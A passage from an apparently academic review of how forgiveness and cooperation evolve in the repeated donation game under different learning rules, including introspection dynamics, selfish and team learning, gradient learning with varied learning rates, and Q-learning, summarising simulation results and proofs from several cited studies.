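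At b = 3, the mixed population almost always plays win-stay, lose-shift. In small groups, this strategy is vulnerable to a player who cooperates only after both players defected. In a group of two, this invader earns 5/3 per round and the win-stay, lose-shift player earns 1/3, so the invader's strategy takes over. Other players would rather copy a win-stay, lose-shift group, where each member earns 2. But anyone who brings win-stay, lose-shift into an invader's group does worse than their partner and soon abandons it. Defectors can then replace the invaders.

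Not every structured population shows this reversal. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) found that combining memory-one strategies with spatial structure greatly increased cooperation in every game they studied. This result, too, concerns cooperation and not the degree of forgiveness.

We can still use the group model to calculate a limit on forgiveness. Its condition for which of two strategies has the advantage takes the same form as the one with σ. For many groups of N players,

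σ = 1 + 2(s − 1)/N

where s is the selection strength for copying between groups divided by that for copying within them. If the two are equal, σ is 1 and dividing the population into groups leaves the limit unchanged. With b = 3, c = 1 and groups of ten, the limit is then 0.67. It falls to 0.57 if players ignore payoffs when they copy other groups, and rises to 0.82 if they respond to payoffs three times as strongly as within their own group.

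Players meet the same people in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from copying. The simulations by Murase and colleagues do not test this prediction, because they include no strategies with intermediate levels of forgiveness.

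## Two players who test changes against each other

Each learner in this section has a single partner, who is also learning. Each improves its strategy by working out what a different one would earn against the same partner, without watching or copying anyone else.

### Introspection dynamics

*Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) studies two players in an infinitely long donation game. Both start with random strategies and then repeat the following steps many times, a procedure known as introspection dynamics.

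1. Chance selects one of the two players.
2. That player draws a random alternative strategy, which may be very different from the present one.
3. The player works out what the alternative would earn per round against the partner's present strategy.
4. The player switches with the probability that the Fermi function gives for the difference between this hypothetical payoff and the current one.

Suppose b = 1 and c = 0.5, and the partner uses GTFT with q = 0.2. A player who cooperates at random in half of the rounds earns 0.35 per round. An alternative strategy that cooperates in 80 percent of rounds would earn 0.44. The player adopts it with probability 71 percent if β = 10, and almost certainly if β = 100.

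The switch helps the partner even more, raising the partner's payoff from 0.20 to 0.38, so the player's lead shrinks from 0.15 to 0.06. If the two players copied each other, the smaller lead would count against cooperation. An introspective player ignores the partner's payoff, so the smaller lead does not affect its decision.

### The partner's later reaction

Introspective players calculate the hypothetical payoff with the partner's strategy held fixed. This matters for forgiveness because they ignore the benefit of being responsive, which comes only later, when the partner learns not to defect against them.

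When a reactive partner's responsiveness is above c/b, a player gains by cooperating as often as possible. If the partner sometimes defects, this means always forgiving those defections.

For example, let b = 1, c = 0.5 and β = 100, and suppose both players use (0.95, 0.3). Each earns 0.429. If one of them considers (0.95, 0.9), which would earn it 0.442, it switches with probability 79 percent. Its responsiveness is then only 0.05. The partner earns 0.49 with its current strategy but could earn 0.90 by always defecting, and will sooner or later try something close to that. The limit on forgiveness is 1 − c/b, the same as for copying players with full payoff memory, but here the player who crosses it gains at first.

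Mutual defection does not last forever either. A player whose partner always defects never has to respond to cooperation, so its p has no effect on its payoff. With the same numbers, a defector accepts about one random alternative in 70. Nearly all the accepted alternatives have a very low q, but their p can be anything. Almost half are responsive enough that the partner would get a higher payoff by cooperating. Cooperation can therefore restart, though it lasts only if the partner becomes responsive too.

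### How much two reactive players earn

Schmid and colleagues set b = 1 and ran the process for a billion steps at each of nine values of the cost c. The table shows some of their results for β = 100. Each act of cooperation adds b − c to the players' combined payoff, so dividing the average payoff by b − c gives the share of moves that were cooperative.

| c/b | Highest joint payoff per player, b − c | Average payoff, two reactive players | Cooperation, two reactive players | Cooperation, two memory-one players |
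|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.538 | 60% | 74% |
| **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.382 | 48% | 60% |
| **0.3** | 0.7 | 0.267 | 38% | 46% |
| **0.5** | 0.5 | 0.114 | 23% | 27% |
| **0.7** | 0.3 | 0.035 | 12% | 16% |
| **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% | 9% |

Even when cooperation costs only a tenth of its benefit, reactive players obtain just 60 percent of the payoff they could. At the same cost, players in the simulations by Glynatsi and colleagues who copied one another based on average payoffs cooperated 98 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the two studies differ in selection strength and other respects.

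Schmid and colleagues report payoffs and cooperation rates, but not the values of p and q that players adopted, so we cannot tell how forgiving these players were. A cooperation rate of 60 percent could come from long spells of GTFT interrupted by defection, or from players who respond to each other only weakly most of the time.

The low rates depend heavily on the choice of alternatives. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, give a formula for how often two introspective players end up with each pair of strategies when they have only two to choose from. We can apply it to ALLD and TFT. If both players have the same β, the odds of finding them both at TFT rather than both at ALLD are

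exp(β(δb − c)) to exp(β(1 − δ)c)

Here δb − c is what a player loses by leaving TFT when the partner uses it, and (1 − δ)c is what a player loses by leaving ALLD when the partner defects. TFT is therefore more common if δ is greater than 2c/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 0.5, games must last more than three rounds on average for this to hold. At β = 10 and δ = 0.9, both players use TFT 94 percent of the time. The full square contains far more unresponsive strategies than responsive ones. Players who draw their alternatives from it cooperate much less, even though the game never ends and β is higher.

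### Simpler players often win

Schmid and colleagues mainly asked what happens when the two players draw from different sets of strategies. They compared reactive and memory-one players with unconditional players, who cooperate with a fixed probability. Memory-one players can use every strategy that the others can, so one might expect them to do best.

At β = 100, however, reactive players earned more than memory-one partners at all nine costs. At c/b = 0.2, for example, the reactive player averaged 0.402 and the memory-one player 0.377. When selection was weaker (β of 1 or 10), the player with the simpler strategies won every match. Memory-one players beat reactive ones only when selection was very strong (β = 1000) and the cost was lowest.

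Yet two memory-one players usually earn more together than two reactive players, which creates a second dilemma on top of the first. With c/b = 0.6 and β = 10, two memory-one players earn 0.154 each. A player who uses only reactive strategies earns 0.184 against a memory-one partner, so reactive players spread. Once everyone is reactive, each earns only 0.140.

Schmid and colleagues attribute simple players' advantage to how easily they find extreme strategies. Suppose a player needs a strategy whose probability of cooperating is at most 0.1 in every situation. One in ten random unconditional strategies meets this condition, compared with one in a hundred reactive strategies and one in ten thousand memory-one strategies. Simpler players therefore stop cooperating sooner when their partner is not worth cooperating with.

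They tested this explanation by changing how players generate alternatives. In one variant, every player drew four random numbers, and simpler players averaged them to get their one or two probabilities. Averages are rarely extreme, and memory-one players now won for every value of the cost. In another variant, simpler players used the most extreme of their numbers instead, and their advantage returned. This is good evidence that the ease of finding extreme strategies matters more here than memory. The ranking therefore depends on the assumption that players pick alternatives at random, because a person who already knows about ALLD does not have to find it by chance.

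### Local search

Introspective players can jump from one corner of the square to another. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) instead study players who try only small changes. A player changes each probability in its current memory-one strategy by at most 0.1. It keeps the new version only if it would earn more than the old one against the partner's current strategy. McAvoy and colleagues call this selfish learning because the player ignores the partner's payoff.

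The simulations covered 100,000 pairs with b = 2, c = 1 and games of about 1,000 rounds. Each pair started with random strategies and continued until neither player had accepted a change in 10,000 attempts. Only about 6 percent of the pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Even fewer took turns cooperating, and nearly all the rest defected.

Reactive strategies make it easier to see why. In the square, the partners that reward cooperation, those with a responsiveness above c/b, form a triangle in TFT's corner, with two sides of length 1 − c/b. Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024), in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*, call it the cooperation rewarding zone. If the partner's strategy is equally likely to be anywhere in the square, the chance that it lies in this zone is the area of the triangle:

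(1 − c/b)²/2

With b = 2 and c = 1, this is 1/8. Seven out of eight learners therefore start with a partner against whom cooperating less gives a higher payoff. The chance that both players start in the zone is 1 in 64. In shorter games, where the threshold is c/(δb), the chance for one partner drops to about 1 in 14 with δ = 0.8.

One responsive player is usually not enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose the first player starts at (0.9, 0.2) and the second at (0.5, 0.4). The second player gains by cooperating more, but it can do so by becoming more generous, which does not make it more responsive. The first player gains by cooperating less. As its p falls, so does its responsiveness, and soon neither player has a reason to cooperate.

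Some pairs outside the zone can still enter it by becoming less forgiving. If both players start at (0.9, 0.45), their responsiveness is 0.45, just below the threshold of 0.5. Each gains by cooperating less, for example by forgiving less. If one player lowers q to 0.35, that player's responsiveness rises to 0.55, and the partner now gains by cooperating more.

The 1-in-8 figure explains why most pairs learn to defect, but it does not predict the 6 percent exactly. McAvoy and colleagues used memory-one strategies and drew the starting probabilities from a distribution that favours values near 0 and 1. For reactive strategies, that distribution would raise the chance of a responsive partner from 12.5 percent to about 18 percent.

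Once both players always defect, neither changes strategy under local search. Cooperating after mutual defection would lower a player's payoff, and changing any other response would not affect it, so the player rejects both kinds of change. Under introspection dynamics, by contrast, players accept half of all changes that leave their payoff the same.

The same strict rule protects the few pairs that cooperate. When both players cooperate in every round, a change in forgiveness affects neither player's payoff, so neither accepts it. Forgiveness therefore stays at the level it had when the pair began cooperating in every round, whereas among copying players it drifts. For reactive players, any q up to 1 − c/b can persist this way.

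Memory-one players have more freedom. Let s be the probability that a player cooperates again after cooperating while the partner defected. In their supplement, McAvoy and colleagues give the known conditions under which cooperation is an equilibrium. With b = 2 and c = 1, these conditions limit the player's probability of cooperating to at most 2(1 − s) after it exploits the partner and at most 1 − s after both defect. A player that cooperated could therefore forgive its partner's defection 90 percent of the time, provided that it cooperates after mutual defection only 10 percent of the time. Against such a player, a steady defector receives help in half of all rounds and earns 1, the same as a steady cooperator.

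### A learner that also cares about the partner's payoff

McAvoy and colleagues propose a different rule, fairness-mediated team learning. A team learner also tries small changes, but judges them by one of two aims. Sometimes it accepts a change only if this raises the two players' total payoff, and at other times only if it brings their payoffs closer together. The probability of choosing the first aim is

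exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is the current difference between the two payoffs and σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the value used for the donation game, a team learner always tries to raise the total when payoffs are equal. At a difference of 0.1 it does so 61 percent of the time, and at 0.3 only 1 percent of the time.

A team learner can lead a selfish partner out of mutual defection. We can follow the process with reactive strategies, again with b = 2 and c = 1.

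1. Both players earn 0. The team learner starts to cooperate occasionally, because each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total.
2. The partner continues to defect. If the team learner's q reaches 0.1, it earns −0.1 and the partner earns 0.2. It now turns to reducing the difference and cuts back its forgiveness.
3. Each of these changes also moves p at random, which costs nothing while the partner defects. Over time the team learner may arrive at a strategy such as (0.7, 0.1), with a responsiveness of 0.6.
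4. The partner still earns 0.2 by defecting but could earn 0.4 by always cooperating. A selfish learner therefore begins to cooperate.
5. The team learner now earns more than the partner. It reduces the difference by returning cooperation more reliably, until both players cooperate in every round and earn 1.

In the simulations, more than 99 percent of pairs with one team learner and one selfish learner reached an efficient and fair outcome. The team learner needs to value both the total payoff and equality. Learners who cared only about the total mostly ended up cooperating with a partner who exploited them, while those who cared only about equality often ended up with payoffs that were equal but low.

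Team learning does not lead to any particular level of forgiveness. McAvoy and colleagues found that the final strategies varied widely. In most runs, both players always continued mutual cooperation, but how they would respond to a defection differed from run to run.

McAvoy and colleagues prove that a pair with a team learner cannot remain in mutual defection in the donation game, because one player's cooperation always raises the pair's total payoff. But in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, cooperating alone lowers the total from 6 to 5, so a team learner has no reason to cooperate first. In that game, only 20 percent of pairs with one team learner reached the efficient outcome, compared with 3 percent of selfish pairs.

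### When selection favours each rule

A team learner never earns more than its selfish partner in the games that McAvoy and colleagues studied. Team learning can still spread, because selfish learners do so badly with each other. To examine this, they let players switch to the learning rule that earns more on average, and varied how many times players could try to improve before comparing payoffs. The results for b = 2 and c = 1 follow.

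| Attempts before players compare payoffs | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **Fewer than about 20** | Selfish learning takes over |
| **About 20 to 60** | Whichever rule is common enough at the start takes over |
| **More than about 60** | Team learning takes over |

A team learner loses payoff in its first attempts at cooperation and needs time to recover the loss. In the long run, two selfish learners earn less than 0.1 each on average, while a team learner and a selfish learner paired together both earn close to 1, so even a single team learner among selfish players does far better than they do. When learning was allowed to finish, team learners took over from a starting share of one in a thousand.

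The contest included only these two rules, so it did not test whether a third could exploit team learners. McAvoy and colleagues also chose σ separately for each game, usually to maximise the team learner's payoff, although a single value of 0.25 gave similar results in their main examples. Team learners also need more information, since they must judge how a change would affect their partner's payoff as well as their own.

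### Copying, exploring and paying attention to payoffs

*The Cooperation Ceiling* proves that cooperation has an upper bound when players learn by copying, and that introspective players can exceed it. Its example is a public goods game without reciprocity, in which players contribute different amounts. In the repeated donation game, the evidence so far suggests the opposite, since blind introspection and selfish local search both produce a lot of defection.

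Combining copying with random exploration can work better. Pal and colleagues simulated 50 players who could respond to how their partner had treated them, how the partner had treated others, or how other people had treated them. When players almost never explored, cooperation was only about 50 percent. When one strategy change in ten was random, cooperative players who relied on direct experience with their partner dominated. When exploration was much more frequent, cooperation fell back to about 50 percent. Players who explore don't check whether a new strategy improves their payoff before adopting it, so the population still relies on copying to separate good strategies from bad ones.

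Introspective partners may also differ in β, which describes how closely they attend to payoffs. Couto and colleagues give each player its own β and let it evolve. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the player with the higher β defects more often and earns more. β therefore keeps rising in most of these games, and average payoffs fall.

Reciprocity can reverse this. Suppose that b = 1, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, and that players choose only between ALLD and TFT. If both have a very high β, they nearly always defect and earn almost nothing. If one ignores payoffs and chooses by coin toss, the other, who still attends to payoffs, switches to TFT whenever the first happens to use it. Both then use TFT at the same time in 37.5 percent of cases, and each earns about 0.21 per round. Couto and colleagues consider the choice between ALLD and TFT only briefly. They find that β may rise without limit, settle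 at a moderate value or split the population into attentive and inattentive learners, depending on how much players value future rounds.

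## Populations of gradient learners

Gradient learners make small changes to their strategies, as players who use local search do. But instead of trying changes at random, they move p and q in the direction that raises their payoff fastest. Isolated pairs still usually end up defecting. In a population, the same selfish rule sometimes leads everyone to GTFT.

### How a player calculates its step

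Each extra unit of cooperation is worth br₂ − c to a player, where r₂ is the co-player's responsiveness. A higher p adds cooperation only after the co-player has cooperated, and a higher q only after it has defected. The gradient formulas that Wolfe and Plotkin use can therefore be written as

change in p = η(br₂ − c) × x₂/(1 − r₁r₂)

change in q = η(br₂ − c) × (1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)

where η is the learning rate and x₂ is the share of rounds in which the co-player cooperates. The denominator accounts for echoes. If a player cooperates once more, a responsive co-player becomes more likely to cooperate, which makes the player itself more likely to cooperate again, and so on.

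Suppose b = 1 and c = 1/2, and a player at (0.9, 0.3) faces a co-player at (0.7, 0.1). The co-player's responsiveness of 0.6 is above the threshold c/b, so the player gains by cooperating more. With a learning rate of 0.2, it moves to about (0.914, 0.318). With a learning rate of 0.01, it moves in the same direction but a twentieth as far. If the co-player used (0.7, 0.3) instead, its responsiveness would be 0.4, which is below the threshold, and the player with a learning rate of 0.2 would move down to about (0.885, 0.288).

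In a population, a player averages these steps over all its co-players. If the average step would take the player outside the square, the player stops at the edge.

The dynamics are simpler if all players share one strategy. In that case, as LaPorte and Nowak (2023) describe in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, p and q both rise if responsiveness is above c/b and both fall if it is below, and the population never crosses from one region to the other. If the steps are small, the path is an arc of a circle around TFT's corner, as in the model of Allen and colleagues. This follows from the formulas above, because p and q change in the ratio of q to 1 − p, which keeps (1 − p)² + q² constant. With c/b = 1/2, only an eighth of the square leads to GTFT. More can happen when learners have different strategies, because a few responsive players can change what is profitable for the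 others.

### Changing partners after every step

In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022) tested how much it matters whether learners keep the same partner. They simulated 1,000 players with memory-one strategies, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and games of 10,000 rounds on average. The probabilities in the players' starting strategies tended to be close to 0 or 1. After each game, both players took a gradient step against the partner they had just met, using the same learning rate of 0.001.

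In one version, the players formed 500 fixed pairs. A few pairs learned to cooperate, but the average payoff ended only slightly above 1, the payoff from mutual defection. In the other version, all 1,000 players changed partners at random after every step. Their average payoff fell at first, then rose unevenly to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The whole population had learned to cooperate, although each player adjusted its strategy only to raise its own payoff.

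The population reached this point after about 100,000 steps per player, or about a million when the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Players who did not use exact gradients, but tried random changes of at most 0.01 and kept those that helped against the current partner, also did much better with changing partners, though some of these populations did not reach full cooperation.

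McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin also calculated how forgiveness evolves in an infinite population of players with reactive strategies. Most players first moved towards ALLD, but some stayed close to TFT. Once defection was common, the players near TFT gained by becoming more cooperative and more forgiving. Because they responded to their opponents' moves, the defectors they met also gained by cooperating more. The population ended up with players who reliably returned cooperation and forgave some defections, but not too many.

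A few reciprocators can influence the whole population because every defector meets them sooner or later. A fixed pair can recover this way only if one of its two members stays responsive. Changing partners helps only when there are enough possible partners. When McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin divided the population into small groups and let players change partners only within their group, the average payoff did not always reach the maximum. They found no simple rule for how large the groups must be.

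The outcome also depends on the game's payoffs. With payoffs of 9, 3, 0 and −1, taking turns exploiting each other earns more than mutual cooperation, and McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin found that large groups learned to take turns. With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, where team learners also struggled, neither fixed nor changing partners reliably produced the best average payoff. Changing partners also can't help if everyone starts at ALLD, because nobody is then responsive.

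### Equal and unequal learning rates

All these players learned at the same speed. Wolfe and Plotkin asked what happens if some learn faster than others. They simulated 2,500 players with reactive strategies, b = 1 and c = 1/2. The starting strategies were spread evenly over the square. Both p and q always stayed between 0.001 and 0.999, which is equivalent to a small rate of mistakes. At every step, each player calculated its average gradient against the whole population, and all players updated their strategies at once.

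In one population, every player had a learning rate of 0.2. In the other, the rates were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.39, so the average was also 0.2. Each player kept its rate for life.

| | All rates 0.2 | Rates from 0.01 to 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| **Forgiveness at first** | Falls to the minimum | Falls to the minimum |
| **Highest p once forgiveness is gone** | Lower | Higher |
| **Final outcome** | ALLD | Close to GTFT |
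| **Payoff per round at that outcome** | 0.0005 | 0.499 |

The highest payoff a whole population can earn per round is just under 0.5, so players at GTFT lose almost nothing to mistakes. Wolfe and Plotkin found the same two outcomes in an infinite-population version of the model, so the difference does not come from chance events in a finite population.

### Why slow learners keep their reciprocity

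At the start, average responsiveness is zero and only about one player in eight exceeds the threshold of 1/2. Every player therefore gains by cooperating less, so p and q both fall. For a player at TFT, p falls more slowly than for anyone else, but it still drops by about 0.03 in the first step with a learning rate of 0.2, compared with less than 0.002 with a rate of 0.01.

The change in p is proportional to how often co-players cooperate, because a player who rarely meets cooperation rarely uses p. As defection spreads, each step therefore changes p less relative to q. Against a population of defectors, q falls 999 times as fast as p. A learner that starts from q = 0.5 loses its forgiveness in 5 steps with a learning rate of 0.2, and in 100 steps with a rate of 0.01. In both cases, p falls by only about 0.0005.

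The outcome therefore depends on how much a player's p has fallen by the time most others defect. Fast learners lose a lot of p because they move while cooperation is still common and p still affects payoffs. Slow learners have hardly moved by then. They later drop almost straight down to the bottom edge of the square, where those who began with a high p end up close to TFT.

With equal learning rates, no player lags behind in this way. The players reach the bottom edge with a higher average p than in the mixed population, but none of them has the highest values of p found there. The mixed population has more players at ALLD and more who reciprocate strongly.

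Wolfe and Plotkin checked this explanation by changing the learning rates after forgiveness had disappeared. The mixed population still went to GTFT when they gave it equal, sufficiently low rates from that point on, and the equal-rate population still went to ALLD when they gave it mixed rates. Differences in learning rate therefore affect the outcome during the collapse, by determining which values of p remain afterward.

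### What decides the outcome at the bottom edge

With forgiveness at its minimum, only p can still change, and it changes slowly because most players rarely cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin proved two conditions under which the distribution of p settles what happens next. Both use a score for each player with responsiveness r:

(br − c)(1 + r)

The score is negative below the threshold c/b and positive above it, and it rises with responsiveness.

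If the average score is positive and forgiveness stays at its minimum, everyone reaches TFT in a finite number of steps. When the average is positive, a player at ALLD gains by raising p. More responsive players gain at least as much, because echoes make reciprocity among them more valuable. Everyone therefore moves towards TFT, which raises the average further.

For example, suppose all players are at either ALLD or TFT. With b = 1 and c = 1/2, an ALLD player scores −0.5 and a TFT player scores almost 1, so the condition holds if slightly more than a third are at TFT. It can hold even when the average p is below the threshold of 1/2, because highly responsive players have more weight in the condition.

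The condition for ALLD is stricter. It multiplies every positive score by 1/(1 − 0.998r)², the greatest weight that echoes could give it when p and q range from 0.001 to 0.999. If the average is still negative after this weighting, everyone reaches ALLD in a finite number of steps. The condition is met, for instance, if 35 percent of players are at ALLD and the rest have values of p spread evenly up to about 0.72. Both conditions apply to any mixture of learning rates.

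Only the proof of convergence to ALLD holds in the full model. When p falls for everyone at the bottom edge, q would fall too if it could, so the players stay there. The proof for TFT has to hold forgiveness at its minimum artificially. In the full model, once everyone's responsiveness exceeds c/b, everyone also gains by forgiving more, so the population leaves the bottom edge before reaching TFT. Wolfe and Plotkin expect such populations to reach GTFT in most situations, but they have not proved it.

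The two conditions are also far apart. A TFT player's score can receive a weight of more than 60,000, so a single TFT player among 2,499 defectors can break the condition for ALLD, while the condition for TFT requires more than 800 TFT players. Neither simulated population met either condition when it reached the bottom edge. The equal-rate population met the condition for ALLD by step 1,900, so its outcome was certain from then on. The mixed population began to forgive again before it met the condition for TFT, and the evidence that it ends near GTFT comes from simulation.

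### How forgiveness returns

By step 4,500, many players in the mixed population had gathered near TFT. They began to forgive while others were still at ALLD, because each gained by ending the runs of retaliation that mistakes cause. Their presence then caused the remaining players to move up through the middle of the square. The slower a player learned, the wider the arc it followed and the more forgiving it was when it reached the right edge. By step 5,800, every player had the maximum p of 0.999, and forgiveness averaged 0.41.

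From there, forgiveness kept rising towards 1 − c/b, or almost exactly 1/2, because players who make mistakes gain slightly by forgiving more if their co-players are responsive enough.

Wolfe and Plotkin proved that the only distribution on this edge in which no player gains by changing q is the one where everyone forgives with probability exactly 1 − c/b − ε, where ε is the minimum probability, here 0.001. The proof requires that players sometimes make mistakes and that c/b is below 1 − 2ε, and it holds for any number of players. The result rules out a lasting mixture of more and less forgiving reciprocators. Less forgiving players give more weight to highly responsive co-players, so if a more forgiving player has nothing to gain by changing q, a less forgiving one still gains by raising it.

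Gradient learners therefore end up at the highest level of forgiveness that defectors cannot exploit. Among copying players, chance can outweigh the slight advantage of forgiving more, but a gradient learner without noise follows even the smallest advantage.

Forgiveness rises slowly toward the end. If everyone has a learning rate of 0.2 and the same strategy on the right edge, forgiveness rises by 0.004 per step at q = 0.1 but by only 0.00003 at q = 0.45. The simulated population was still changing when the run ended after 25,000 steps.

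One player, at about (0.68, 1), was also still exploiting the others. As average forgiveness approached 1/2, several very forgiving players had begun to lower their p, because defections now went unpunished often enough to be profitable. Most of the population responded by forgiving less, which made exploitation less profitable, and the other exploiters returned to the edge.

To test whether the exploiter would also return to GTFT, Wolfe and Plotkin took a sample of 125 players, multiplied their learning rates by 100 and ran the simulation for ten billion more steps. The exploiter came back to within 0.004 of GTFT, and the others moved closer still. This supports convergence, but a smaller population with much larger learning steps might not follow the original path exactly.

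### Why GTFT is at rest but not stable

At the limit, GTFT is an equalizer, so if everyone uses it, no one can raise their payoff by changing p or q. The gradient is therefore zero, and everyone's strategy stays the same. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) prove in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that among memory-one strategies too, equalizers are the only points inside the strategy space where a uniform population stops changing.

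Players at a point with zero gradient return to it after some small disturbances but not others. If everyone becomes slightly less forgiving, responsiveness rises above c/b and forgiveness increases again. But if everyone becomes slightly more forgiving, responsiveness falls below c/b, and each player gains by lowering both p and q. With equal learning rates, the population then follows the circle around TFT's corner down to the bottom edge. There, p is just below 1/2, which is too low to reward cooperation, so the population continues to ALLD.

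Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population cannot return to GTFT after such a disturbance if all players share one strategy and one learning rate η, and ηb is at most (1 − c/b)². With their parameters, ηb is 0.2 and the limit is 0.25. The bound ensures that no single step can cross the threshold. In a simulation with 250 players, raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth sent an equal-rate population to the bottom edge. A population with mixed rates also moved away from GTFT at first, but its slow learners kept a high p, and it returned after some oscillation.

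The proof does not cover players who end up at different strategies, so Wolfe and Plotkin tested that case with 500 simulations for each kind of population. In each simulation, they shifted the strategies of a random share of the 250 players, between 1 and 100 percent, by up to 0.01 in random directions.

| | Equal rates | Mixed rates |
|---|---|---|
| **Populations tested** | 500 | 500 |
| **Populations in which all players recovered the maximum p** | 0 | 500 |

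No player in any of the equal-rate populations recovered the maximum p. The result was this clear partly because p started at its maximum, so the disturbances could only lower it, which tends to reduce responsiveness. Because the disturbances were small, the experiment shows that mixed populations correct minor deviations but doesn't show that they could withstand a large group of defectors.

### Other benefits and population sizes

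Wolfe and Plotkin repeated their main simulation for a range of benefits and for populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. They also varied the gap between players' learning rates, from no gap to half of the players at 0.01 and half at 0.39. They ran 25 populations for each combination.

Cooperation became more common as the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) rose. Below a certain ratio, populations did not cooperate however much their learning rates varied. At intermediate ratios, they cooperated only if their learning rates varied enough, so more varied populations could cooperate at lower ratios.

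The gradient formula suggests why variation matters less at high benefits. Against the evenly spread starting population, a player at TFT gains by cooperating less when b/c is 2, but gains by cooperating more from the first step when b/c is above about 3.6. At the higher ratio, the player's gains from games with other strong reciprocators outweigh its losses in the rest. Players near TFT then have a reason to keep p high even if they learn as fast as everyone else.

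Population size mainly affected how predictable the outcome was. Populations of 10 players with the same benefit and the same variation often ended differently. With 1,000 players, populations that shared these conditions nearly always ended the same way, and a sharp boundary separated the conditions that led to ALLD from those that led to GTFT. The outcome depends on which values of p survive the collapse of forgiveness, and in a small population this depends on whether a slow learner happens to start near TFT.

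### Is variation in learning rates necessary?

Like unequal learning rates, noise in learning can keep or restore strong reciprocators. Wolfe and Plotkin gave all players the same rate again but added a small random shift to every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05. With either amount of noise, the population reached a high p and a forgiveness level near GTFT's, though players were more widely spread with the larger shifts. Unlike unequal rates, which only preserve values of p present at the start, noise creates new ones, some of them high.

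Noise did not restore cooperation in isolated pairs. Of 1,000 pairs of noisy learners, 98.9 percent cooperated in less than 5 percent of rounds by step 1,240, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. This fits the view that reciprocators need a population to influence, but the pairs and the population were not tested under the same conditions. The pairs had a learning rate of 0.02 and random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.001. Over the time it takes the gradient to move a strategy a given distance, this noise shifts it only about a third as far as the weaker noise in the population did. The pairs also had less time to recover. At their learning rate, 1,240 steps move a strategy no farther than 124 steps at a rate of 0.2, and the mixed population took thousands of steps to recover from its unforgiving phase. The result therefore leaves open whether stronger noise or more time would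 restore cooperation in pairs.

The effect of changing partners is harder to explain. In McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin's model, all players had the same learning rate and still reached full cooperation, while Wolfe and Plotkin's equal-rate population ended at ALLD. The two models differ in several ways.

| | McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin | Wolfe and Plotkin |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategies in the main simulations** | Memory-one | Reactive |
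| **Starting strategies** | Mostly near 0 or 1 | Spread evenly |
| **Payoffs T, R, P, S** | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 |
| **Basis of each step** | One random partner | Average over everyone |
| **Equal learning rate** | 0.001 | 0.2 |
| **Outcome with equal rates** | Full cooperation | ALLD |

Wolfe and Plotkin attribute the success of random re-pairing to the short encounters. A player who learns from one random partner at a time gets a noisy estimate of its average gradient, and noise can rescue a population. But with steps of only 0.001, most of this noise averages out over many encounters. The infinite-population calculation also led to cooperation, even though it uses only the average step.

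The other differences may matter at least as much. The larger strategy space cannot be the whole explanation, because the calculation with reactive strategies also ended in cooperation. But that calculation started with strategies concentrated near the edges and corners of the square, including TFT's corner, so more strong reciprocators were present at the start. In the memory-one simulations, starting with evenly spread strategies also led to cooperation, but took about ten times as long. Neither study combines reactive strategies, an even start and random re-pairing in the same game. That combination would show whether short encounters alone can replace unequal learning rates.

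The square's edges also affect the two models differently. When players average over everyone, a full defector stays where it is as long as the average gradient points downwards. When players learn from one partner at a time, another defector cannot push a full defector any lower, but a reciprocator can raise its forgiveness. The next defector may undo this increase, so the effect is small, but it always favours cooperation.

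In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) study gradient learners who cooperate with a fixed probability, regardless of what their partner did. They prove that the average dynamics lead to full defection whether players always change partners or always keep them. Cooperation can grow if pairs stay together only after both have cooperated, since cooperators then spend more time with each other.

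Even then, the players have to differ. In games of two rounds, cooperation grows only if

b × (variance of the cooperation probabilities) > 2c

If everyone cooperates equally often, the variance is zero and one partner is as good as another. Cooperation rates lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4, and b must be more than 8c. (The paper gives 4c, which does not follow from its formula.) Longer games relax this requirement. Diversity helps here because it gives cooperators better partners to stay with, whereas among reactive players it preserves the few who make cooperation worthwhile for everyone else.

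## Learning the value of each move by Q-learning

A Q-learner estimates the value of each move, usually plays the move with the higher estimate, and updates that estimate based on the result. It has no p and q to adjust, unlike a gradient learner. It does not need to be given the game's payoffs in advance or its partner's strategy. Two Q-learners can learn to cooperate, typically by playing win-stay, lose-shift rather than GTFT.

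### A table of eight values

A player who remembers one round can be in four situations: both players cooperated, only the partner defected, only the player defected, or both defected. For each situation, the player keeps one value for cooperating and one for defecting. Each value estimates the total payoff from making that move now and the best moves afterwards. Each round of delay multiplies a payoff by the discount factor δ, which has the same effect as the continuation probability.

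After each round, the player updates the value of the move it just made:

new value = old value + η × (payoff + δ × best value in the new situation − old value)

where η is the learning rate. With probability ε, the exploration rate, the player ignores its values and tosses a coin. It therefore makes the lower-valued move with probability ε/2, which looks like a mistake to the partner.

Suppose that b = 3, c = 1, δ = 0.9 and η = 0.2, and that only the partner defected in the last round. In this situation the player values cooperating at 13 and defecting at 12.6, so it forgives. The partner defects again. The player earns −1 and is back in the same situation, where the best value is 13. The new value of cooperating is

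13 + 0.2 × (−1 + 0.9 × 13 − 13) = 12.54

This is below 12.6, so the next time only the partner defects, the player will retaliate. With an exploration rate of 2 percent, a single update has reduced its probability of forgiving from 99 percent to 1 percent.

### Always, never or sometimes

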